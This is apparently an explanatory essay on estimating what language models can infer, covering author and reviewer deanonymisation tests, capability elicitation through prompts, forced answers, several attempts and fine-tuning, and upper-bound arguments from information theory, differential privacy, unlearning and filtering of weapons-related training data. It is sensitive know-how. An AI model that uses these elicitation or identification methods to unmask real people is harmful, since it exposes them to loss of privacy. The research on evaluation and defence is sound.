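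Real steps are rarely independent, so multiplying average accuracies can give an estimate that is too low or too high. Suppose the average step succeeds 90% of the time because half the questions are easy (100% at every step) and half are harder (80%). Multiplying the averages predicts that the model will get 66% of four-step questions right, but it gets 70%. If every question instead has three steps that always succeed and one that succeeds 60% of the time, the average is still 90%, but the model gets only 60% of questions right.

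A model may also backtrack after reaching an absurd intermediate result, or make a mistake and still reach the right answer. For example, in the chain about Belgrade's airport, a model that names the wrong inventor still reaches the right element if the surname has five letters.

### Choosing a prompt

A prompt can explain the task, specify a format or persuade a reluctant model to try. The British writer whom Claude Opus 4.7 recognized from a description of a jiu-jitsu move used a very persuasive prompt, which he reproduces in *Claude knows who you are*. He told Claude that it had consistently identified him in other tests, and that another Claude had just identified him in the conversation the text came from.

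Such a prompt can also give away part of the answer. This one suggests someone who writes online and experiments with AI, which narrows the candidates. The writer therefore tried it without the description of the move, and Claude did not name him. He had also cleared his custom instructions, changed his account name and told Claude not to search. Other testers should also run the prompt alone, because that score is the baseline for the prompt.

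Trying many prompts and reporting the best result overstates a model's ability. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of 20 prompts, and the tester tries each prompt on a different set of 100 questions. The best prompt will appear to be about 59% accurate by chance alone. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

### Forcing an answer or letting the model abstain

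A model that declines to answer a question may still be able to answer it. Desai and colleagues found that refusals can depend mostly on the interface. Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they ran it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the API.

They also tried two prompts with each interface on 500 of the comments. In the long prompt, they asked the model to list evidence and give its best guess even if it was unsure. In the short one, they asked only which Reddit user had written the comment.

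| Prompt and interface | Comments for which Fable named someone | Correct names | Share of names that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 65% |
| Short, API | 296 | 157 | 53% |
| Long, Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 50% |
| Long, API | 480 | 181 | 38% |

Fable identified the writers of 4% of these comments with the short prompt in Claude Code, and 36% with the long prompt through the API. A tester who used only the short prompt in Claude Code would have underestimated its ability. Both figures would be lower for the full set of comments, because the sample included extra comments by writers Fable knew well.

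Moving the short prompt from Claude Code to the API produced 262 more names and 135 more correct ones, so the model had often refused in Claude Code when it could have given the right name. Changing to the long prompt as well produced another 184 names but only 24 more correct ones, so with the short prompt through the API, the model had mostly refused when it couldn't give the right name.

Refusals were much more common in Claude Code, and most of them mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person. It is unclear why they were more common there, because Desai and colleagues had replaced Claude Code's instructions with their own, switched off its tools and removed the account's email address.

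Requiring a model to answer reveals ability that refusals would hide, but it also adds guesses. Testers should therefore apply the same rule about abstaining when they measure the floor as they do in the test itself.

### Reasoning effort

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence on how effort affects test results. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models far more tokens than usual and let them submit many answers to each question. In half the runs, they told the models whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from increasing the usual token budget to the larger one.

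| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
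| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The usual budgets on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were already large, so the small gains there don't show that effort is unimportant. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times larger changed almost nothing. The FrontierMath figures are uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems.

Newer models also made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving. Testing with a small fixed budget therefore underestimates newer models more, which can make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues consider even their results a lower bound, because they used only simple methods that work on any benchmark.

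Extra effort also helps a model recall answers, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the model derived more of them. Extra effort may also make a model more willing to answer. Desai and colleagues compared effort levels on Reddit comments through Claude Code, where Fable often declined to answer. If they counted refusals as wrong answers, some of the improvement at higher effort may come from fewer refusals.

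### Allowing several attempts

If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

When *p* is 10%, ten attempts give a chance of 65%, and 50 attempts give more than 99%.

Giving a model several attempts helps only if someone can recognize the right answer. An investigator with ten possible locations for a photograph can compare each one with Street View, but ten people who might have written an anonymous letter are much harder to check. Choosing the most frequent answer works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any wrong one. If it names the right city 10% of the time and a particular wrong city 30% of the time, more attempts will only make the wrong city look more certain.

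In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a perfect judge could gain by choosing among the answers of 21 models on 16 benchmarks. If the judge picked the best model for each question, the error rate would fall by an average of 54% compared with the best single model. If it could also pick the best of several answers, the error rate would fall by 82%. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which develops software for choosing between models.

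Those percentages are weighted heavily toward benchmarks that models have nearly solved, where avoiding two mistakes in a hundred questions counts as a large reduction in errors. Across all the benchmarks, the average error rate in the first comparison fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%. The calculation also assumes a hypothetical judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing. Fowler and colleagues did correct for the problem that affects testers who report only their best prompt. Without the correction, picking the model with the best average over ten runs would have overstated accuracy by up to 8.7%.

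Letting a model try again has a similar limitation. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the smaller gain depends on someone being able to pick out the right answer, because a question counted as solved if any submitted answer was right. Feedback can also give the answer away, since a model that learns "yes" is wrong can answer "no" without deriving it.

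Attempts at the same question are far from independent. In each of the five runs by Desai and colleagues, Fable named the right Reddit user for about 30% of the comments. If the runs had been independent, it would have been right at least once for about 83% of the comments. Instead, it was right at least once for 37% (456 of the 1,240 comments with five usable answers). For most comments, *p* was close to either zero or 100%. The formula can describe repeated attempts at a single question, but it fails if the tester uses the average accuracy of a whole test as *p*.

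### Tools, search and subquestions

Running code can help a model avoid arithmetic mistakes, but searching can lead it to the finished answer, so the tester has to check the log. Personal information can also get into the prompt without the tester noticing. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Claude Code identified the account's owner as the author of a text and quoted the owner's email address. They therefore ran nearly all of their authorship tests through the API.

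Agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to inference. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions refusals, technical failures and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots), and argues that people can fix such problems by hand in a small test when the aim is to find the best an agent can do. Solving a CAPTCHA for an agent doesn't do any of its reasoning, but suggesting a better search term might, so the tester should record every intervention.

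Splitting a question into parts can show that a model is able to do every step but doesn't find the right sequence by itself. However, the tester can end up doing the reasoning instead. "In which city do drivers make hook turns?" is much easier than "Where does this commenter live?", because the tester has already picked out the one clue that matters.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes experiments in which a stronger model builds a harness for a weaker one. On BigToM, which tests reasoning about what story characters believe, the best harnesses turned the questions into skills and rules for the weaker model to apply, and its score rose without any change to its weights. The paper suggests evaluating the stronger model by the quality of its harness, which makes sense because the stronger model had done much of the reasoning in advance.

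A tester who wants to measure the weaker model can have it write its own subquestions, or can give it the same general instructions for every item, written by someone who hasn't seen the items.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on example questions and answers can bring out an ability that prompting can't, especially if earlier training taught the model to refuse. It can also teach the model something new. If a few dozen examples produce a large improvement, the model could probably do most of the task already. If the improvement comes after tens of thousands of examples, the model may have learned the task from them, as Allen-Zhu and Li's small models learned which months are even-numbered.

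Even a few fine-tuning examples can teach the model how common each answer is. If most of the people in the examples live in the United States, the model will learn to guess that country more often. One control is to fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same examples with the answers shuffled. This copy learns the format and the frequency of each answer, but not how to infer the answer from the text. It may also learn to ignore the text, so a large difference between the two copies doesn't prove that the correct examples taught a new skill.

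A failure after fine-tuning isn't conclusive either, because the result can depend on the method, as it did for Gemma and the hidden cities.

### Why Claude Opus 4.8 stopped naming people

In April 2026, several people besides Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 could name them from new writing. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, on May 28. Users who repeated their tests on Opus 4.8 found that it declined to guess far more often. One little-known writer, whom Opus 4.7 had often identified, found that Opus 4.8 never named them correctly, even when it agreed to guess.

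Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 not to identify people. If so, a tester should be able to recover the ability by other means. For example, the model might choose the right author from ten similar bloggers, or match Opus 4.7 after fine-tuning on a few examples of naming authors. Refusals alone are weak evidence of trained reluctance, because a model may also refuse when it has no idea. They would be stronger evidence if Opus 4.8 refused more often for writers it knew well. One user noticed that Claude sometimes listed people very close to the right one in its reasoning, then said it didn't know. This could be reluctance, or Claude may have narrowed the field without being confident enough to choose.

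Alternatively, Opus 4.8 may have lost some of its ability to recognize authors, perhaps because its training data changed. If so, it should do worse than Opus 4.7 with every prompt, interface and effort level, and also when choosing from a list. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.8*, describes improvements across benchmarks, but a model can improve on those and still get worse at recognizing authors.

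Claude models had been able to identify one blogger since Opus 4.5, and tests suggest that Opus 4.8 had not completely lost this ability. At high effort, it named the blogger from 500 words of an unpublished post, even though the most obvious clues were missing. With another text, it guessed only after four rounds of persuasion, and its first 20 names did not include the blogger. Opus 4.7 identified the blogger from that text without refusing, at the same effort level and with the same prompt.

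The conditions of the tests may also have changed. Anthropic added a control for reasoning effort to claude.ai when it launched Opus 4.8, so some users may have compared the two models at different effort levels. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, one user's analysis in Japanese, points out that Anthropic also regularly updates the instructions it gives models there. Fable's hundreds of extra refusals in Claude Code show that the interface can make this much difference even with the same model. If changed conditions were the whole explanation, the two models would do equally well through the API with identical prompts and settings.

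Some of the drop may be due to who ran the tests. Opus 4.7 had named most of the people who came back to try Opus 4.8, and a few of those successes were probably lucky. Even an equally capable model would do somewhat worse on that group than Opus 4.7 did.

Trained reluctance is probably part of the explanation, because Opus 4.8 resisted guessing even when one user kept the prompt and effort level the same. The wrong guesses are harder to interpret. The model may have become worse at the task, or training it not to name people may also have made its guesses less accurate. Whatever the cause, it didn't affect Anthropic's later models for long, since Opus 5.5 identified who wrote almost half the ICML reviews.

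To tell the explanations apart, a tester would need to choose writers without regard to whether Opus 4.7 had named them. Both models would receive the same new texts several times through the API, both as an open question and with a list of possible authors. If Opus 4.8 did worse only on the open question, it would still know enough to recognize the writers, and the problem would be either reluctance or difficulty retrieving their names. If it also did worse with the list, it would be more likely to have lost the ability. Fine-tuning both models on a few examples could then show whether reluctance was also affecting their choices from the list.

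## Setting an upper limit on what a model can derive

Test results give only a lower bound on what a model can derive. Even if nobody had found a way to make Claude Opus 4.8 name an author, it might still have been able to. But people often want an upper bound. A conference may want to know that no model can identify its anonymous reviewers, and a developer may want to know that its model can't work out a missing step in making a pathogen. These claims have to cover attempts that nobody has made yet, so they need an argument as well as a test.

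An argument for an upper limit on what a model can derive can start from the amount of information in the evidence, a limit on what many answers reveal together, the premises the model lacks, or how fast its success grows with effort. These starting points support very different claims, and only some of those claims hold for models that don't exist yet.

### Counting the bits in the evidence

Even the cleverest guesser can't reliably pick one person out of a crowd from too few clues. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so singling out one of 8 billion people takes log₂(8 billion), or about 33 bits. A fact true of a share *s* of people supplies log₂(1/*s*) bits.

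| Fact about a person | Share of the world's population | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Is a woman | about 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| Has a birthday on May 15 | about 1 in 365 | 8.5 |
| Lives in Melbourne | about 1 in 1,500 | 10.6 |
| Reviewed for ICML in 2020 | about 1 in 2.4 million | 21.2 |

The first three facts together supply about 20 bits, which leaves roughly 7,000 people. Bits add up like this only when the facts are independent. For example, if you already know that someone lives in Melbourne, learning that they speak English adds almost nothing.

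Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. This is possible because the three attributes together provide up to roughly 31 bits of information: 15 from about 30,000 ZIP codes, 15 from the roughly 30,000 possible birth dates of people under 80, and one from sex. Singling out one person in a population of 250 million, about the size of the country in 1990, requires only 28 bits. Some people still share all three attributes because some ZIP codes have far more residents than others.

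Fano's inequality extends this reasoning to guesses that are sometimes wrong. Let *X* be the right answer, one of *M* possibilities, let *Y* be the evidence, and let *p*ₑ be the probability that the guess is wrong. In the form given in *Quantum information theory*, the inequality is

*H*(*X*|*Y*) ≤ *H*₂(*p*ₑ) + *p*ₑ log₂(*M* − 1).

Here *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains after someone has seen the evidence. *H*₂(*p*) is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *p*:

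*H*₂(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The inequality holds because the guesser's remaining uncertainty can't be larger than the average number of bits needed to tell them the right answer. Someone who knows the answer can first say whether the guess is right, which takes *H*₂(*p*ₑ) bits on average. If the guess is wrong, they also have to say which of the other *M* − 1 possibilities is right, which takes at most log₂(*M* − 1) more bits.

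If all the possibilities are equally likely to begin with, the uncertainty starts at log₂ *M*. The information *I* that the evidence supplies must then satisfy

*I* ≥ log₂ *M* − *H*₂(*p*ₑ) − *p*ₑ log₂(*M* − 1).

For the 3,342 ICML reviewers, log₂ *M* is 11.71 bits. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.4% of the time, so *p*ₑ was 0.446. By the formula, the average review must have supplied at least 11.71 − 0.99 − 5.22 = 5.5 bits. The formula also shows that if the average review supplied at most 3 bits, no model could name the right reviewer more than about 33.5% of the time.

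The limit is as high as a third because Fano's inequality restricts only the average amount of information. Three bits would normally narrow 3,342 reviewers to about 418. But suppose one reviewer in four signs the review and the other reviews reveal nothing about who wrote them. Each signed review supplies 11.7 bits, so the average is about 3 bits, yet anyone can name a quarter of the reviewers.

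A stricter limit is possible if no single piece of evidence can reveal much. Suppose each reviewer answers only three yes-or-no questions. There are then eight possible sets of answers, and a guesser who names one person for each set can be right about at most eight of the 3,342 reviewers, or 0.24%. Someone who designs an anonymous survey should therefore limit what any one response can reveal, not just what responses reveal on average.

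A model can't exceed either limit by thinking more. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) describes the usual setting as a chain, in which the truth affects the data and the estimate depends on the truth only through the data. A model that reasons longer may use more of the information in a text, but it can't add any.

The calculation for the reviewers overstates the starting uncertainty, which was less than 11.7 bits because some people reviewed more papers than others. More seriously, it leaves out the information in the model's weights. The words "hook turn" help identify a city only if the reader knows where drivers make hook turns. If *W* stands for what the model has stored, the relevant quantity is *I*(*X*; *Y* | *W*), the information the text gives to a reader who already knows *W*. This can be much larger than the information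 it gives to a reader who doesn't. A cap has to hold for the best-informed reader, including one with a search engine.

Nobody can calculate how many bits of information a page of ordinary prose contains about its author. The 5.5 bits for the reviews is a minimum inferred from one model's success, and a better model would raise it. For free text, Fano's inequality can therefore convert a measured success rate into a minimum amount of information. It can't set a maximum success rate without a separate reason to believe the information is limited, and usually the only such reason is a restricted format, as with the three questions. Even then, five forms from the same person could supply up to 15 bits, more than enough to single out one of 3,342 reviewers.

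### Adding up many answers

A hospital might refuse to release its records but answer statistical questions about them, such as how many patients in a given group have diabetes. It might also add a small error to each answer, so that no single answer reveals anything definite about one patient. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied how large the errors have to be to protect patients' privacy.

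In the proof, the database is a list of *n* patients, each marked 1 if they have diabetes and 0 if they don't. A question names a group, and the true answer is the number of ones in it. Suppose that every published answer is within *E* of the truth, and that someone finds a candidate database whose counts are also within *E* of every published answer. Some patients may have diabetes in the real database but not in the candidate. The real count for this group is its size, and the candidate's count is zero. Both counts are within *E* of the same published answer, so the group contains at most 2*E* patients. The same reasoning applies to the opposite mistakes, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4*E* patients. With 1,000 patients and answers off by up to 10, any candidate that fits all the answers is right about at least 960 patients.

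This version of the argument needs an answer for every possible group, and the number of groups is astronomical. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that a computer can reconstruct nearly the whole database from a manageable number of answers if the errors are well below √*n*, which is about 32 for 1,000 people. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes what a standard textbook calls the fundamental law of information recovery, that overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy. For the same reason, checking a model's answers one at a time doesn't limit what someone can infer by combining them.

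The discovery led to differential privacy, which limits the total. Take two databases, *D* and *D*′, that differ only in one person's record. A procedure for answering questions has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every possible set of outputs *S*,

Pr(output from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(output from *D*′ is in *S*),

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. Someone who sees the output can therefore hardly tell whether the record was there, as long as ε is small. The composition rule is that losses add up. If *k* answers have losses of ε₁ to εₖ, the total loss is at most

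ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

The table shows what this means when each answer has a loss of 0.1. The last column is for a reader who starts out 50% sure that a patient's record contains one particular value rather than another.

| Number of answers | Total loss | Largest change in the odds | Highest certainty afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |

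One answer is almost harmless, but fifty together could be enough to settle the question. The rule gives the worst case. More refined versions give a lower total for long series of answers, but with a small chance that the bound fails. The hospital can set a limit on the total in advance and stop answering when it reaches that limit.

Like the count of possible forms, this limit doesn't depend on how clever the reader is or what else the reader knows, so it would hold for any future model. But it covers only the difference that one person's record makes. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer knows that one of the participants smokes. The insurer will conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer. This may harm him, but the insurer would have reached the same conclusion if he hadn't taken part. Differential privacy doesn't prevent such conclusions, and a study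 that prevented them would have been useless.

The same goes for seemingly harmless personal facts. If someone knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, publishing that average reveals her height to them, whether or not she was counted in it.

Developers can train a language model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training document affects it. Such a model might be unable to reveal that a certain person's comment was in its training data. It could still infer from a mention of hook turns that the commenter lives in Melbourne, because many documents say that drivers make them there. The protection also weakens when a private fact appears in many documents. If the privacy loss is 0.1 per document and 100 documents give someone's address, the total can reach 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. A model trained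 without differential privacy has no such limit.

### Deleting a fact and everything that implies it

A developer might argue instead that the model lacks the premises it would need to derive a fact. If the fact was deleted, the model would have to pass Wu and colleagues' deep-unlearning test, which requires that the remaining facts not imply the deleted one.

Adding one more relative to their example, in which the fact to delete is that Wyatt is Camila's child, shows why the test is so hard to pass. Suppose that Wyatt has a sister, Willa, and that the model knows four facts:

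- Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Wyatt's sister is Willa.
- Camila's child is Willa.

The two facts about Xavier imply that Wyatt is Camila's child (under the rule that counts stepchildren), and so do the two about Willa. The developer therefore has to delete at least one fact from each pair. Even that may not be enough. If the developer deletes "Wyatt's father is Xavier" but "Willa's father is Xavier" remains in the model, the model may infer the deleted fact because Willa is Wyatt's sister, and then use it to infer that Wyatt is Camila's child.

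In the full data, with 400 family relationships and 48 rules, properly deleting a single fact could require deleting more than ten. For over half of the facts, Wu and colleagues found 6 to 17 different sets of deletions that would work and contained nothing unnecessary. They scored each unlearning method by the largest share of any such set that it removed. The best average score was 75% when methods had to keep at least 80% of the other facts.

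Removing 75% of the necessary facts is not enough to set an upper limit, because a model needs only one intact chain to derive a target fact. Wang and colleagues, who tested deletion on the Harry Potter novels, also averaged their scores over chains. Their best selective deletion on Qwen3.5 scored 0.94. Each target fact had about 32 supporting chains in their reference data, so that score is equivalent to leaving about two chains intact.

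The developer also has to find all the chains. Wang and colleagues searched for them by asking the model for related facts and by reading unmentioned names from its internal activations. On Gemma 4, this search found 1,376 valid chains, about half the 2,794 found by searching a reference graph built from the novels. Using the model's answers alone, they found only 828. The results also got worse as they tried to delete more facts, with the average score on Qwen3.5 falling from 0.99 for 50 target facts to 0.73 for 200.

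Most knowledge doesn't follow strict rules the way family relationships do. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of deleting the fact that someone is a company's chief executive. The model might still retain the facts that this person attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. Neither fact implies the deleted one, but together they make it a good guess. A test based only on strict implication would count the deleted fact as gone.

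Strict implication can also exclude too little. Every theorem follows from its axioms, which nobody would delete. By this test, a model that knows the axioms can never unlearn a theorem, even one far beyond its ability to prove. A model's inferential reach depends on how much effort a derivation takes, as well as on whether the remaining facts imply the answer.

### Filtering out a whole subject

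Deleting an entire subject before training removes most of the premises together, so there is no need to search for individual chains. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biological knowledge related to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. In their stricter version, they removed every document containing at least two keywords from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In another version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

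O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of the filtering with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to the danger but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge was as good as before.

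O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models given earlier kinds of safeguards after their initial training.

But the filtered models could still use facts they were given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research abstracts and tested the models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well with the abstract. Another safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes text on the subject, helped with this weakness, but no combination of defenses withstood further training together with supplied text. Filtering therefore supports a claim about what a model can do without documents or web search, but provides little evidence about what the same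 model can do with them.

Filtering individual words works better than filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, hiding only the medical passages in each document. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance.

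The advantage of filtering grew with model size in these experiments, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. They recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in those documents.

A filtered model can also catch up quickly in some respects. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how many tokens of medical research text a filtered model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Glarou and Jaggi then changed the training so that, after every 50 ordinary steps, one step deliberately made the model worse at predicting a set of medical documents. With this change, the model needed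 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, and there was little damage outside medicine and biology.

*Deep Ignorance* measured something different, so its 300 million tokens can't be compared directly with these figures, which look much worse. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers without learning much medicine, so it will reach Glarou and Jaggi's threshold before it can answer exam questions. Even so, 2 million tokens is about 0.01% of what their model was originally trained on.

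*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead describes a method that concentrates knowledge of a subject in one part of the model during training, so that developers can remove that part. In tests on biology and military topics in Wikipedia, the method removed more of the subject than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it made training less efficient.

These experiments measure how well a model knows or relearns a subject, but not whether a strong reasoner could reconstruct the missing knowledge from what remains. The filtered models had at most 6.9 billion parameters and were weak at reasoning, so their failures are weak evidence about how a leading model with the same gaps would perform. Since models can recover a hidden city from scattered distances, a developer who relies on filtering needs to test for reconstruction separately. One way would be to filter a harmless subject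 out of a much stronger model's training data, give the model plenty of time to think, and ask it questions whose answers follow from neighboring subjects.

### Extending a curve of measured results

Where no firm limit is available, a tester can measure how success changes with effort, evidence and the number of candidates, and estimate what would happen under harder or easier conditions. If *p* is the success rate, a simple model is

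ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* log₁₀(effort) + *c* log₁₀(evidence) − *d* log₁₀(candidates).

The left-hand side, the log-odds, can take any value, while the predicted success rate stays between 0% and 100%. The tester estimates *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from the results, then enters the most effort and evidence that anyone is likely to use and the smallest plausible number of candidates.

Here is an invented example in which only the effort changes.

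| Tokens per question | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | −2.94 |
| 100,000 | 8% | −2.44 |
| 1 million | 12% | −1.99 |
| 100 million (predicted) | 26% | −1.03 |

Each tenfold increase in effort adds about 0.48 to the log-odds, so the prediction for 100 million tokens is 26%. Before relying on this prediction, the tester should check whether extrapolating from the two smaller budgets gives the result measured at the largest one tested. Here the extrapolation gives 12.6%, close to the measured 12%.

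The tester then has to add a margin. Part of it covers chance, because with 200 questions a measured success rate of 12% could easily reflect a true rate of 8% or 17%. A larger part may have to cover better models and methods. If the last new model raised the log-odds of success by 1 at the same effort, another improvement of that size would bring the prediction to 49%. A developer could defend a claim that success would stay below 30% for the current model with current methods, but not for the next model.

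Lermen and colleagues, for example, tested matching LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts with up to 89,000 candidates. They extrapolated the results to 100 million candidates and predicted that their system would still match 27% of people at 90% precision. A straight line through their results for 1,000 and 89,000 candidates gives 35%. Fitting different points therefore changes the prediction by 8 percentage points, before accounting for chance.

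For their simpler method, which only searches for similar profiles, the extended line reaches zero. That zero comes from the shape of the line, because nothing in the method rules out finding a match among 100 million people. In an experiment with Reddit users, they fitted a line to results from just three candidate pool sizes, ranging from 100 to 10,000, and predicted a match rate of about 35% for a million candidates. They call this a coarse estimate with large margins of error.

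They also left out pools of ten candidates to avoid overstating their system's success. That precaution is right for showing that a system works, but a tester who wants to show that one doesn't work has to use whichever reasonable fit predicts the most success.

A curve can fit the data well and still suggest the wrong upper limit. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to level off at just over 60% as its reasoning effort increased. Its scores were much higher with the adapter, which showed that the harness had caused the ceiling. More data from the same harness would not have revealed this.

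A series of zeros is even less informative, because there is no trend to extrapolate. Claude Fable 5.2 named no unfamiliar Reddit users at the lowest effort, but it named a few at the highest. New models can also break a trend. A curve fitted to the ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026 would hardly have predicted the scores that September.

An average curve can hide the risk to the people who are most exposed. A model's success on Reddit comments depends heavily on how familiar it is with the writer, so a low average across all users is weak evidence that well-known users are safe. A tester should fit separate curves for different groups and base any limit on the group that is easiest to identify.

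### Which claim each argument can support

| Argument | Claim it can support | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| There are only a few possible messages | No one can identify more than a stated share of people from these messages alone | Information from other sources, or more messages from the same person |
| The total privacy loss is small | One person's record changes the odds of any conclusion by at most a stated factor | Conclusions from general facts, or a private fact repeated in many records |
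| The remaining facts don't imply the answer | The model can't derive the answer from the listed facts by the listed rules | A fact or rule missing from the list, an educated guess, or facts supplied in the prompt |
| Filtering removed the whole subject | The model doesn't know the subject, and relearning it takes at least a stated effort with known methods | Search, supplied documents, or a model strong enough to reconstruct the subject |
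| Success grows slowly with effort | This model will probably stay below a stated success rate up to a stated effort | A new model, prompt or harness, or people unlike those in the test |

A conference that wants to keep its reviewers anonymous could therefore set a firm limit on how well a model can identify them by publishing only a few scores per paper, although the limit would weaken with each further score from the same reviewer. If the conference publishes the full text of the reviews, it has to rely on measured success rates plus a margin, and measure again whenever a better model comes out.
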